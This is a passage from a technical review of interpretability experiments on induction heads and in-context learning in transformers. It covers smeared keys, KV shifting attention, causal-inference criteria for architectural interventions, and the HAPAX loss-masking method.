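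The structure of these models makes that result easy to interpret. Apart from a final rescaling, the logits are a sum of contributions from the heads and a direct path from the current token. The direct path carries no information about earlier text, so all in-context learning must come from the heads, and removing a head roughly subtracts its share. In models with MLPs, the contributions no longer simply add up. Removing a head can disrupt a neuron that has nothing to do with in-context learning, or have little effect because the neuron can still work with another head's input. The grade for "most" therefore falls to medium in small models with MLPs. The large models have no grade because Olsson and colleagues did not ablate them. The compute needed to ablate every head grows faster than the size of the model.

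Even in the attention-only models, this ablation method misses part of what a previous-token head does. The method keeps attention patterns fixed, so an induction head still attends to the right place after the experimenter removes the previous-token head that guided it there. Removing most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that damage to a model's ordinary predictions leaves more tokens for it to predict from context.

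The grades make sense for the claim that trained models use induction heads, because ablation acts on those heads in ordinary models, while smearing changes the keys of every head and produces a different model. For claims about development, it is less clear which evidence should rank higher, since ablation cannot show what would have happened if training had gone differently. The smeared-key experiment shows that changing the architecture so that one layer can perform induction is enough to produce the jump in a model that otherwise lacks it. Şahin and colleagues studied a separate question, whether in-context learning needs induction heads in order to develop, by suppressing the heads with a training method called HAPAX.

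### What else a smeared key can do

Smearing gives every head information about the previous token, which a head could use for something other than induction. Suppose a story has introduced several characters as "Mr" or "Mrs" somebody, and the current word is "said". A head with smeared keys could look for tokens that came after "Mr" or "Mrs" and raise the probability of those names. This would improve predictions late in a text, but it would not be induction, because the head would not be matching the current token to an earlier one. An ordinary one-layer model could not do this, just as it could not do induction. The smeared-key result fits the hypothesis that induction heads drive in-context learning, but it would also fit a mixture of induction and other uses of the previous token.

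A small experiment shows that models don't always use smeared keys for induction. The post *using mechanistic interpretability to find in distribution*, published on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes attention-only models trained on 24-letter sequences, each made of a six-letter block repeated four times. The one-layer model with smeared keys mostly copied the letter five places back and suppressed the last few letters, which worked without any matching because every block had the same length. Its loss was 1.24, compared with 1.40 for an ordinary two-layer model. On unfamiliar 12-letter strings whose correct continuation was to repeat the last six letters, the smeared-key model's loss was 0.73 and the two-layer model's was 6.42. These results are weak evidence about natural text, because the models were tiny and the task could be solved with a shortcut. But they show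 that researchers need to check which mechanism a modified model has learned, even when its performance matches the prediction.

Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a one-layer transformer could solve their recall task once they added a simple convolution, which blends neighbouring tokens. This supports the idea that one-layer transformers fail at recall because they cannot mix neighbouring tokens before attention compares them. Because recall requires matching, success on this task is more specific evidence than an improvement in the in-context learning score. But a convolution has many possible uses in a model of natural language, as do the more recent Canon layers, which also mix neighbouring tokens.

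Researchers could also try to change when induction heads form without giving the model a new operation. Muşat and colleagues proved that, in a simplified transformer, the time an induction head takes to emerge grows with the square of the input length. If the same is true of language models, training on shorter inputs should make induction heads, and any in-context learning that depends on them, appear earlier. But shorter inputs would change what else the model could learn from context, so this test would have its own confound.

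### KV shifting attention

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, applied the same idea to values as well as keys, and tested it in much larger models:

$$\hat{k}_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \hat{v}_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}$$

Each key-value head learns its own four coefficients. The coefficients in each pair start between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, but training can move them to any value, including negative ones.

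Xu and colleagues prove that one layer with one such head can represent an idealised induction head exactly, assuming unlimited numerical precision. The idealised head attends to each earlier token according to how well that token's predecessor matches the current token, with a small penalty for distance. The construction sets $\alpha_1 = 0$, $\alpha_2 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, so each position's key comes entirely from the previous token and its value entirely from the token at that position. As $\sigma(\alpha)$ approaches 0, smeared keys approach the same arrangement. This doesn't contradict the one-layer bound, because the proof of that bound relies on each key depending on a single token.

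The ordinary two-layer construction that Xu and colleagues use for comparison only approximates the idealised head. It also needs twice the width, because the residual stream must hold both a token and its predecessor. Shifting the keys therefore makes induction easier and frees space that the model can use for other things.

On artificial sequences that required induction, a one-layer model with KV shifting learned the task perfectly, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model. Giving the ordinary model four layers did not make it learn faster. Xu and colleagues also had models memorise which token followed each of about 200 fixed pairs, a task that should not benefit from KV shifting, and found that the shift neither helped nor hurt. This control suggests that the shift does not improve learning in general, but it does not rule out other ways of using the previous token to search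 the context.

Larger models also scored higher with KV shifting. With 2.9 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the average score on eight benchmarks was 38.57 with KV shifting and 36.45 without it. With 19 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the averages were 38.83 with it and 38.06 without it. Xu and colleagues trained each of these models only once, though at 1.5 billion parameters KV shifting gave a lower training loss with all five random seeds they tried.

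It is less clear that the improvement came from better in-context learning. Xu and colleagues tested the 2.9-billion-parameter models on three formats of MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects.

| Format | Ordinary attention | KV shifting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, five solved examples | 37.26 | 40.88 | 3.62 |
| Multiple choice, no examples | 33.14 | 37.13 | 3.99 |
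| Cloze (not multiple choice), no examples | 30.41 | 32.17 | 1.76 |

Adding five examples raised the KV shifting model's score by 3.75 points and the ordinary model's by 4.12. If KV shifting mainly helped models learn from examples, the KV shifting model should have gained more. Xu and colleagues suggest that KV shifting may help a model compare the listed options, which would use context even without examples. They interpret the smaller gain on the cloze format as a sign of faster learning of facts about the world.

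Part of the benefit may come from easier optimisation. At a very high learning rate, training of the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model broke down with all five seeds, while training with KV shifting remained stable. Xu and colleagues think this may partly explain KV shifting's clear lead in training loss at 2.9 billion parameters, since they trained those models at a high learning rate.

The coefficients of the trained 2.9-billion-parameter model indicate more directly how it used the shift. Induction calls for a key mainly from the previous token and a value mainly from the current one. Xu and colleagues' starting values would have given about 32 of the 128 key-value heads this arrangement by chance, but only 17 had it after training. In 102 heads, the key and value both came mainly from the same token, much as in ordinary attention. Induction may still have been important, since 17 heads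 may be plenty and the model could also build the usual two-layer circuit. But training moved heads away from the arrangement the design was meant to encourage, so it is hard to attribute the benchmark gains to induction alone.

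## When does a change of architecture test the mechanism and not something else?

A new architecture can change a capability in two ways. It can strengthen or weaken the mechanism under test, or it can help or hinder the model in some unrelated way. If $A$ is the architecture, $M$ the strength of the mechanism in the trained model and $C$ the capability score, the causal diagram has two paths:

$$A \rightarrow M \rightarrow C \qquad\qquad A \rightarrow C$$

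A change of architecture can affect the capability through the mechanism $M$ (the mediated effect) or directly (the side effect). With smeared keys, any gain from induction is mediated, and any gain from other uses of the previous token is a side effect. If researchers only compare the scores of a model trained with the change and a model trained without it, they measure both effects together.

The training data, the learning rate and the random seed, which determines the starting weights, also influence both the mechanism $M$ and the capability $C$. A lucky seed could give a model strong induction heads and, separately, good few-shot accuracy. Among models that share an architecture, $M$ and $C$ can therefore be correlated even if neither causes the other. Changing the architecture avoids this problem, provided that any side effects on $C$ that don't go through $M$ are small or measurable.

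### Conditions for a valid test

The philosopher James Woodward argues that, roughly, $X$ causes $Y$ if an intervention on $X$, meaning a surgical change to it, would change $Y$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for an intervention, from work by Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock. They place the following demands on an architectural test.

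| Condition on the intervention | What it requires of a change of architecture |
|---|---|
| It alone sets the value of $X$ | The architecture fixes the mechanism's strength, whatever the seed and data |
| It has no route to $Y$ that bypasses $X$ | The architecture affects the capability only through the mechanism |
| Nothing that causes it affects $Y$ by another route | The researchers' reasons for choosing the architecture don't also raise its score, as extra tuning would |
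| It leaves the other causes of $Y$ unchanged | Model size, compute and the model's other mechanisms stay as they were |

A placebo effect violates the second condition. Suppose a drug does nothing, but being treated helps patients recover. Patients given the drug will then recover more often than those who aren't, even if the experimenter decides who gets it. Similarly, a new attention layer could raise scores just by adding parameters, even if the mechanism it was meant to support contributes nothing.

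An intervention is "fat-handed" if acting on one variable also means acting on another. Eberhardt and Scheines warn in *Interventions and Causal Inference* that methods for inferring causes from experiments need adapting in such cases. Cutting a transformer to one layer is an extreme example, since it removes much more than the induction circuit. Almost every architectural change is fat-handed to some extent, because a model's mechanisms share one residual stream and one training loss. Researchers can't avoid side effects altogether, so they have to check whether these are large enough to explain the result.

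Many architectural changes also break the first condition. Eberhardt and Scheines distinguish hard interventions, which alone determine a variable, from soft ones, which shift it but leave its other causes in place. Assigning people incomes at random would be a hard intervention. Giving one group an extra \$10,000 a year would be a soft one, because education would still affect what people earned. Using a one-layer transformer is a hard intervention on the standard induction circuit, because the circuit cannot form in one layer, whatever the seed. Smearing keys is a soft one, because each model still has to learn to use the smeared keys. Among smeared-key models, a lucky seed could still improve both induction and few-shot accuracy without one causing the other. The fair comparison is therefore between all models with the change and all models without it. Selecting only the modified models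 that formed strong induction heads would bring back the original problem.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients in a trial don't take the drug they were assigned. One solution is to use the assignment as an instrumental variable. Lousdal (2018) lists three basic assumptions for this in *An introduction to instrumental variable assumptions, validation and estimation*. The assignment must affect whether patients take the drug (relevance), it must affect recovery only through the drug (exclusion), and it must share no causes with recovery (exchangeability). These assumptions are very close to Woodward's conditions but not identical, as Reiss (2005) explains in *Causal Instrumental Variables and Interventions*.

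In an architectural test, the architecture corresponds to the assignment and the mechanism to the drug. Researchers can check relevance by measuring the mechanism in both models, for example with the prefix-matching score. Exchangeability mostly holds by design, since the researchers decide which runs get the new architecture. Exclusion is much harder to establish. According to *Understanding the Assumptions Underlying Instrumental Variable Analyses*, data can sometimes show that exclusion is false but can never confirm it. If modified models improve at tasks that the mechanism cannot help with, the architecture has side effects, and these may affect the capability under test too. Even if they don't improve, a more specific side effect is still possible.

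### Four ways to change a mechanism

Researchers can make a mechanism impossible, build it in, change when it forms, or vary its strength, and these designs test different claims.

Making a mechanism impossible gives the clearest answer when the capability survives, because this shows that the mechanism isn't necessary for it. If the capability disappears, the cause could be the loss of the mechanism or of anything else the change removed. A narrower change leaves fewer alternative explanations. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer transformers to label an image by finding its match among two labelled examples. The second layer normally had eight heads, and most became induction heads to some degree. When the researchers switched off all but one of these heads throughout training, the network still learned the task almost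 perfectly, whichever head they kept, though the jump in performance came later. This shows that no particular head was necessary, but it doesn't test whether the task needs induction, because every network could still form one induction head.

Giving a model a ready-made mechanism tests whether the mechanism is enough to produce the capability. The smeared-key experiment supplied the previous-token half of the induction circuit. Singh and colleagues supplied various parts by "clamping", which means fixing chosen activations throughout training at the values a perfect version of the part would produce. Clamping a previous-token head's attention pattern hardly changed the shape of the loss curve. Clamping everything the first layer contributes, and keeping it separate from the rest of the residual stream, shortened the jump from about 200,000 training iterations to about 75,000. When they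 clamped the whole matching operation, so that the network only had to learn to copy, the loss fell smoothly with no jump. If they had clamped only the attention pattern, they might have concluded that previous-token heads have little to do with the jump. A negative result from this kind of experiment may mean only that some other part was still missing.

Changing when a mechanism forms tests claims about development. If few-shot learning depends on induction heads having formed, delaying the heads should delay few-shot learning. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) describes image classifiers trained with a penalty on neurons that respond mainly to one class. The penalty lowered accuracy throughout training when it was applied from the start, but did almost no harm when it began at the fifth epoch (pass through the data), just after an early burst of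 such neurons. The networks may have needed these neurons only early on, or a strong penalty may do more general damage while the weights are still close to random. Applying an equally strong penalty on some unrelated property at the same times would help separate these explanations.

The stage of training also matters because the same activation can hurt at one stage and help at another, so a mechanism's role in the finished model doesn't always show its role during development. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines sentences that mention one person twice and another once, where the right continuation is the name mentioned once. For a while early in training, the models chose the right name less often than chance. Disrupting the activation at the repeated name's second mention improved their choices at that stage but made them worse after training.

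Varying a mechanism's strength produces a curve instead of a single difference, and a curve is less likely to arise by chance. With smeared keys, for example, researchers could fix the blending weight at several values and check whether the capability rises with induction. But side effects usually grow with the strength of the intervention too. Şahin and colleagues suppressed copying at two strengths, leaving 31.7% of training tokens out of the loss in one model and 52.5% in another. The stronger version cut accuracy at repeating random sequences by 89%, compared with 66% for the milder one. They treat the stronger version as a stress test because it may also remove useful training signal unrelated to copying. A graded test is most convincing when the mechanism's strength doesn't track the size of the intervention, for example when the mechanism stops getting stronger although the researchers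 keep increasing the change. If the capability levels off there as well, a side effect is a less likely explanation.

### How much of a gain passes through the mechanism?

Suppose researchers think a new attention layer improves few-shot learning by strengthening induction heads. They train models with and without the layer, then ablate the induction heads in the modified model.

| Model | Few-shot score |
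|---|---|
| Standard | 0.15 |
| Modified | 0.40 |
| Modified, induction heads ablated | 0.35 |

The new layer raises the score by 0.25, but ablating the induction heads lowers it by only 0.05. On this calculation, the mediated effect is 0.05, a fifth of the gain, and the other 0.20 is a side effect. Researchers who compared only the first two rows would have thought the results confirmed their explanation.

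The quantity calculated here is the natural indirect effect. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define it for activation patching, where $a$ and $a'$ are two prompts, but the same formula works if they are two architectures:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

$Y(a, M(a'))$ is the score of the modified model with the mechanism at the strength it has in the standard model. Ablation reduces the mechanism to zero, so the example assumes that the standard model has no induction heads. If it has weak ones, ablation removes more than the new layer added. Researchers can check this by ablating induction heads in the standard model too. If that model's score fell from 0.15 to 0.13, the new layer's contribution through induction heads would be nearer 0.03 than 0.05.

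The usual instrumental-variable estimate, which divides the change in the outcome by the change in the exposure, would be five times too large in this case. If the new layer raised the average prefix-matching score from 0 to 0.5, the estimate would be $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$, which implies that raising prefix matching from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to the few-shot score. Only 0.05 of the gain passed through the induction heads, so the estimate should be $0.05/0.5 = 0.1$. A smaller change in the mechanism makes the error larger, as Lousdal warns. If prefix matching had risen by only 0.1, the side effect of 0.20 would have added 2 to the estimate instead of 0.4.

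Even the figure of 0.05 is uncertain, because other components may compensate for the ablated heads. When Singh and colleagues removed the strongest induction head from a finished network, accuracy fell by about one percentage point, although that head could reach 98% accuracy without the other induction heads. If other components took over half of the ablated heads' work in the invented example, the heads' normal contribution would be 0.10. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call the assumption that an intervention does not activate dormant parallel circuits "pathway exclusivity". Ablation can also do damage unrelated to induction, in which case 0.05 is too high.

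Even without compensation, there may be no single correct share. The mechanism's value can depend on the other changes that came with the new architecture, and finding out requires a fourth score, from a standard model with the mechanism at its modified strength. Vaidvanathan and colleagues divide the total effect into the effect of the mechanism alone, the effect of the bypass alone, and an interaction:

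$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

The table applies this to three invented values of the missing score.

| Standard model with mechanism added | Mechanism alone | Other changes alone | Interaction | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.20 | +0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.25 |

Ablation lowers the modified model's score by 0.05 in all three cases. In the top row, the mechanism gives no gain without the other changes. In the bottom row, it could provide 0.15 of the gain by itself, but much of its effect overlaps with that of the other changes. Its share of the gain is then 20% when measured by what the modified model would lose without it, and 60% when measured by what the standard model would gain from it.

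Interactions of this kind are large in some trained models. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 medium on the name-completion task, once with the interaction included and once without, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.15. In GPT-2 small, ablating all 144 heads did less harm than ablating just the 26 in the circuit. They also prove a limit on the interaction:

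$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the mechanism's output, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and the last term measures how sharply the rest of the model's computation curves. With prompts that differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, both changes were small and the two rankings almost matched (0.996). The proof covers two prompts in one model. Two separately trained architectures probably differ much more than such prompts do, so researchers have little reason to assume the interaction is negligible.

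The fourth score is also hard to obtain. Separately trained models encode information differently, so researchers can't simply move activations from one to the other. Clamping can supply the mechanism while a standard model trains, but the rest of the model then adapts to it.

### Confounds and their controls

A modified model may do better only because it is larger or does more computation. In *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026), Mamba layers have more parameters than transformer layers, so a Mamba model is larger than a transformer with the same number of layers. Researchers often can't match both parameters and compute at once, and then they need a separate comparison for each. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes a procedure that compares a new architecture with its baseline at five compute budgets, using the same data and tokenizer, and then trains billion-parameter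 versions for longer to see whether the gain lasts.

This procedure makes the total effect more trustworthy, but it can't show which mechanism produced the effect. A sham modification would help with that. For smeared keys, researchers could blend in the key from 50 tokens back instead of the key from the previous token. The model would have the same number of parameters and do almost the same computation, but the blend would not help an attention head find the token that followed an earlier match. Any gain that remained would therefore have another cause.

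The new architecture may also be easier to train or suit the chosen learning rate better. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) compares the official Mamba-2 with another recurrent model on a recall task, using five seeds at each learning rate.

| Learning rate | Mamba-2 | Other model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.867 | 0.967 | +0.100 |
| 0.003 | 0.955 | 1.000 | +0.045 |
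| 0.01 | 0.606 | 0.330 | −0.276 |

At the default learning rate of 0.001, Mamba-2 was well behind. Both models did best at 0.003, which cut the gap by more than half. At 0.01, both became unstable and their order reversed. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that recurrent models succeed at recall only within a narrow range of learning rates, so earlier comparisons may have understated their ability. For ordinary language modelling, *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that careful tuning can almost eliminate the differences between architectures in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

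The control is to search the same wide range of learning rates for each architecture and compare the best results. Training time also needs care, because runs of equal length favour whichever architecture learns faster. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) recommends longer runs to see whether the slower architecture catches up. If it does, the modification made the capability quicker to learn, which is a weaker result than making it possible.

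A difference between two architectures can also come from their random seeds. In *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), one favourable seed accounted for a lead that lasted through 30 checkpoints, so researchers need several runs of each architecture. Giving both architectures the same seed doesn't guarantee that they start from the same weights. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment that removed some position-related terms from attention. Of the 140 blocks of weights that the two models shared, 53 started with different values, because the program used its random numbers in a different order when it built the smaller model. The experiment first suggested that removing the terms greatly changed how much a model benefited from one form of training data over another, with an estimated interaction of −0.69. After the researchers copied the shared starting weights from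 one model to the other, the estimate was +0.07, and its interval included zero. The reduced model still performed worse overall, but there was no longer evidence that removing the terms changed the benefit of the data.

Changing the loss or the data can weaken a model just by giving it less to learn from. The control is an equally large change that leaves the mechanism intact. Şahin and colleagues did this by training another model with the same number of randomly chosen tokens left out of the loss. An architectural change can also alter the learning signal, though indirectly. If a new layer quickly learns to predict common word pairs, the rest of the network is left with different errors to correct.

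When a capability survives the loss of a mechanism, another mechanism may have replaced it. Feucht and colleagues found that language models have a second set of induction heads, which work in parallel with the ordinary ones but copy whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. A model that could not form ordinary induction heads might rely more on these. An experimenter who looked only for the usual attention pattern would miss them and might conclude that the capability does not need induction at all. It is safer to test the modified model for the computation itself, for example with random tokens for token copying and translation for concept copying, and then to ablate the components responsible.

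The score may also measure the mechanism instead of the capability. If researchers suppress copying and then use a score that mostly reflects copying, the score will fall whatever happens to other kinds of in-context learning. Şahin and colleagues conclude that the standard in-context learning score has this flaw. Lin and Liu use the term "metric sufficiency" for the assumption that a measure reflects the property of interest. Researchers can guard against this problem by choosing tasks whose answers the mechanism could not produce directly and by measuring the mechanism's strength separately. Otherwise, the arrow from $M$ to $C$ in the causal diagram holds almost by definition.

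### From the modified model to the original one

Even a test that passes all these checks measures the mechanism's effect in the modified model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when causes don't simply add together, the effect of one depends on the values of the others, so a causal effect is relative to a background context. Architecture is part of that context. In the bottom row of the invented interaction table, the same mechanism has an effect of 0.15 in the standard model and 0.05 in the modified one. The original model might also implement the mechanism with a different circuit, or form the same circuit without relying on it.

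Clinical trials have the same limitation. As Lousdal explains, an instrumental-variable estimate usually applies only to "compliers", the patients who take the drug if the trial assigns it to them and not otherwise. It gives no information about patients who would take the drug in either case. A one-layer transformer resembles a complier, since it forms an induction head with smeared keys but not with ordinary ones. Deeper transformers, which are the ones people use, form induction heads with either kind of key. The one-layer result is strong evidence about models that respond to the change, but researchers have to argue separately that it holds for the rest.

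Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, connect this problem to the theory of transportability, which specifies when a causal conclusion from one setting holds in another. An intervention supports a claim about the conditions in which researchers tested it. Extending that claim to another setting requires assumptions about what the two settings share. For an architectural test, the main assumptions are that the two models implement the mechanism similarly and that the capability depends on it similarly in both.

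Researchers can partly test these assumptions by finding the mechanism in the original model and ablating it. If the capability falls in both models, and falls further where the mechanism is stronger, the modified model is a reasonable guide to how the original works. This result would not show whether the original needed the mechanism to develop the capability.

To test a developmental claim, researchers can change when the mechanism forms in the original architecture. Singh and colleagues did this by changing the training data. Adding image classes delayed induction heads by slowing the learning of the matching step, and adding labels delayed them by slowing the learning of the copying step. Both changes also make the task harder, so a delay in the capability would not be enough to show that the mechanism caused it. Results from interventions with different side effects would strengthen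 the evidence. Smearing the keys, clamping activations and leaving copyable tokens out of the loss all affect induction but have little else in common. If the capability followed the strength of induction in all three cases, side effects would be an unlikely explanation.

Some modifications can also be reversed gradually. With smeared keys, researchers could train a series of models with blending weights closer and closer to 1, the value for ordinary keys, and measure the mediated effect in each. If the effect per unit of induction stayed about the same, they could reasonably expect a similar effect in the ordinary model. If it changed sharply, the result from the most heavily modified model would be a poor guide to the ordinary one.

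## Does in-context learning still develop when induction heads are suppressed?

The smeared-key experiment made induction easier and produced more in-context learning. Şahin and colleagues ran the opposite test, making induction harder and checking which abilities were missing at the end of training. Their method, HAPAX, keeps the ordinary transformer but changes which tokens count towards its loss. It is named after *hapax legomenon*, a linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

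### Leaving copyable tokens out of the loss

HAPAX ignores a token if that token and the one before it have already appeared together, in the same order, earlier in the input. For an input $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the ignored positions are

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } 1 < i < j \,\}$$

and the loss is the average over the remaining positions $\mathcal{U}$:

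$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{U}} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

In the sequence A B C A B D, HAPAX ignores the second B, because A B has occurred before. It keeps the second A, which induction could not have predicted, and D, where an induction head would wrongly predict C.

This rule penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it. At the positions included in the loss, the correct next token is never one that followed the current token earlier, so the model lowers its loss by avoiding such tokens. Şahin and colleagues saw signs of this in the HAPAX model, whose accuracy at repeating natural text fell during training.

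Training for the billion-parameter HAPAX model ignored 13.2 billion of 41.7 billion tokens (31.7%), and the model ended up 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at continuing repeated random sequences. The table compares both models at step 5,000 of 19,900 with a control model, whose training ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random.

| Model | Accuracy on repeated random sequences | Loss on held-out text |
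|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens ignored | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Ignoring nearly a third of the tokens had almost no effect on copying unless those tokens were the copyable ones. But the control run stopped at step 5,000, too early to compare few-shot accuracy at the end of training.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) helps explain why the choice of tokens matters so much. It found that the formation of induction heads depends strongly on how often pairs of adjacent tokens repeat and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second. HAPAX leaves the repetition in the text but reduces that reliability to zero at the positions that count toward the loss.

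*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) reports a similar result in a much smaller model, a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters. Wang and Murfet used a statistical measure to find the tokens most closely tied to the model's induction circuit, then retrained the model with different weights on those tokens, four times for each weight. A weight of zero almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. A weight of four made them form sooner, and the models often had three instead of the usual one or two. Wang and Murfet were studying how to control the circuit, so they did not test few-shot learning.

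Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads directly, but the models still learned to copy as long as copying lowered the loss. When they penalised the prefix-matching attention pattern, the model learned to copy by attending one position away from the usual one. When they reset the weights of every head whose prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3, a 160-million-parameter model developed about three times as many induction heads as normal.

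### Tasks with and without the answer in the input

In an extractive task, such as picking the first of three listed words, the answer is in the prompt, so the model can solve the task by copying. In an abstractive task, the model has to produce an answer that the question does not contain, so copying generally doesn't work. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should continue with "Cairo".

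HAPAX made the model much worse at extractive tasks. The ordinary model picked the first of three words with 94.9% accuracy, compared with 19.1% for the HAPAX model. The HAPAX model did worse on all but one of the extractive tasks where the two models differed significantly.

On 34 abstractive tasks, with five solved examples in each prompt, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% accuracy and the HAPAX model 19.5%. But some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. In one task, the model has to name the instrument a musician plays, and there are only four possible answers. The ordinary model got 23.9% right. When Şahin and colleagues used only examples whose answers differed from the correct one, it got 0.0%. Over all 34 tasks, this restriction lowered the ordinary model's average to 15.1% and raised the HAPAX model's to 22.1%.

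| Type of task (number) | Ordinary, any examples | HAPAX, any examples | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts and sequences (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying whole passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |

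Excluding the correct answer from the examples removes one bias but introduces another, because HAPAX trains models to avoid repeating what came before, and the correct answer is always one the examples have not shown. For instance, if the task is to decide whether a review is positive or negative and the right answer is "positive", all five examples must say "negative". A model that always chose the missing label would be right every time. The HAPAX model scored 36.8% on this task and the ordinary model 2.7%, but some of that difference may come from avoiding the label in the examples rather than from understanding the reviews.

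Translation and word-form tasks allow a fairer comparison because their answers rarely repeat, so the restriction makes almost no difference. The HAPAX model did better on both. It gave the correct plural of a noun 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the ordinary model, and a model can't produce the plural of a new word just by avoiding earlier answers. These results are good evidence that abstractive few-shot learning can develop with much less copying, but weaker evidence that suppressing copying improves it.

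Timing also counts against the idea that the burst of induction heads makes these abilities possible. In two further pairs of runs, the ordinary models' in-context learning score peaked at step 1,600. Accuracy on the abstractive tasks, with the answer excluded, stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose at the same time in the ordinary and HAPAX models. If the burst had been necessary, the HAPAX models should have improved later or not at all.

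### A score that mostly measures copying

As the HAPAX model got better at abstractive tasks, its in-context learning score got worse. In the two other pairs of runs, the ordinary models reached a score of 0.45 nats at step 1,600 and then stayed at about 0.42. Step 1,600 is roughly 3.4 billion tokens into training, within the period when Olsson and colleagues saw the phase change. The HAPAX models' scores stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became steadily more negative.

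A simple calculation shows how copying can produce most of the score. Repeated pairs are more common late in a text, because there is more earlier text to repeat. Suppose that induction could predict 10% of tokens at position 50 and 35% at position 500, and that learning to copy lowers the loss on each such token by 2 nats. The score then rises by

$$(0.35 - 0.10) \times 2 = 0.5 \text{ nats},$$

even if no other prediction improves. A model that avoids repetition has the opposite problem, since its predictions suffer most where repetition is most common.

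Şahin and colleagues checked this by recomputing the score using only tokens that induction could not have predicted. The ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared, and its score no longer differed significantly from the HAPAX model's. Both models still improved at using context to predict these tokens, but gradually.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues used the score to measure in-context learning both when they ablated heads and when they smeared keys. Their experiments are still good evidence that induction heads produced the jump in the score, but the jump was mostly an improvement in copying.

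### How much induction was left

HAPAX did not eliminate induction heads, since one head still reached a prefix-matching score above 80%. That head developed gradually over 1,800 steps instead of abruptly.

Even that score may overstate how much the HAPAX model copied. Of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model. The training rule would encourage such heads, because a model has to find the earlier continuation before it can avoid it. This also makes the 66% fall in copying harder to interpret, since a model would fail the repetition test whether it had never learned to match tokens or had learned to match them and suppress the result. A short period of ordinary training at the end could help distinguish these cases, because copying should return quickly if the model can already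 match tokens.

Some tendency towards prefix matching may exist before training. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from the partly trained ordinary model and inserted it into an untrained copy. The highest prefix-matching score in the copy's later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads whose scores rose were also among the strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of ordinary training.

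The HAPAX model also developed heads that copy whole words and concepts, of the kind Feucht and colleagues found. HAPAX ignores only exact repetitions of token pairs, so it does not suppress these more abstract forms of induction. The results therefore apply only to token-level induction and do not show whether few-shot learning needs some broader kind of matching.

The stricter version of HAPAX ignored 52.5% of tokens and also treated similar tokens as matches, such as "National" with and without a leading space. It averaged 10.9% on the abstractive tasks, or 12.8% with the answer excluded. Both scores were lower than the ordinary model's, although it did better at translation. Abstractive learning may have needed some of the induction that this version removed, or the model may have lost too much of its training signal. A control that ignored a random 52.5% of tokens would help separate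 these explanations.

The main results come from one random seed. Two other seeds, run on different hardware and with a different number format, gave the same overall pattern, with one or two heads above 80% under HAPAX and eight or nine without it. In one pair of larger models, with 2.8 billion parameters each, the HAPAX model averaged 25.2% on the abstractive tasks and the ordinary model 23.0%. But all these models were weak few-shot learners. At a billion parameters, for example, neither the HAPAX model nor the ordinary one got more than about 2% of Polish words right. More capable models may depend on induction in ways these tasks cannot detect.

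### Do function-vector heads grow out of induction heads?

If induction heads do not account for abstractive few-shot learning, function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples demonstrate, are the leading alternative. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt first averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task $t$, which gives $\bar a^t$. They then took prompts with the answers shuffled among the examples, so that Greece might be paired with Beijing, and replaced the head's output with this average. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer $y$:

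$$S_{\mathrm{FV}} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

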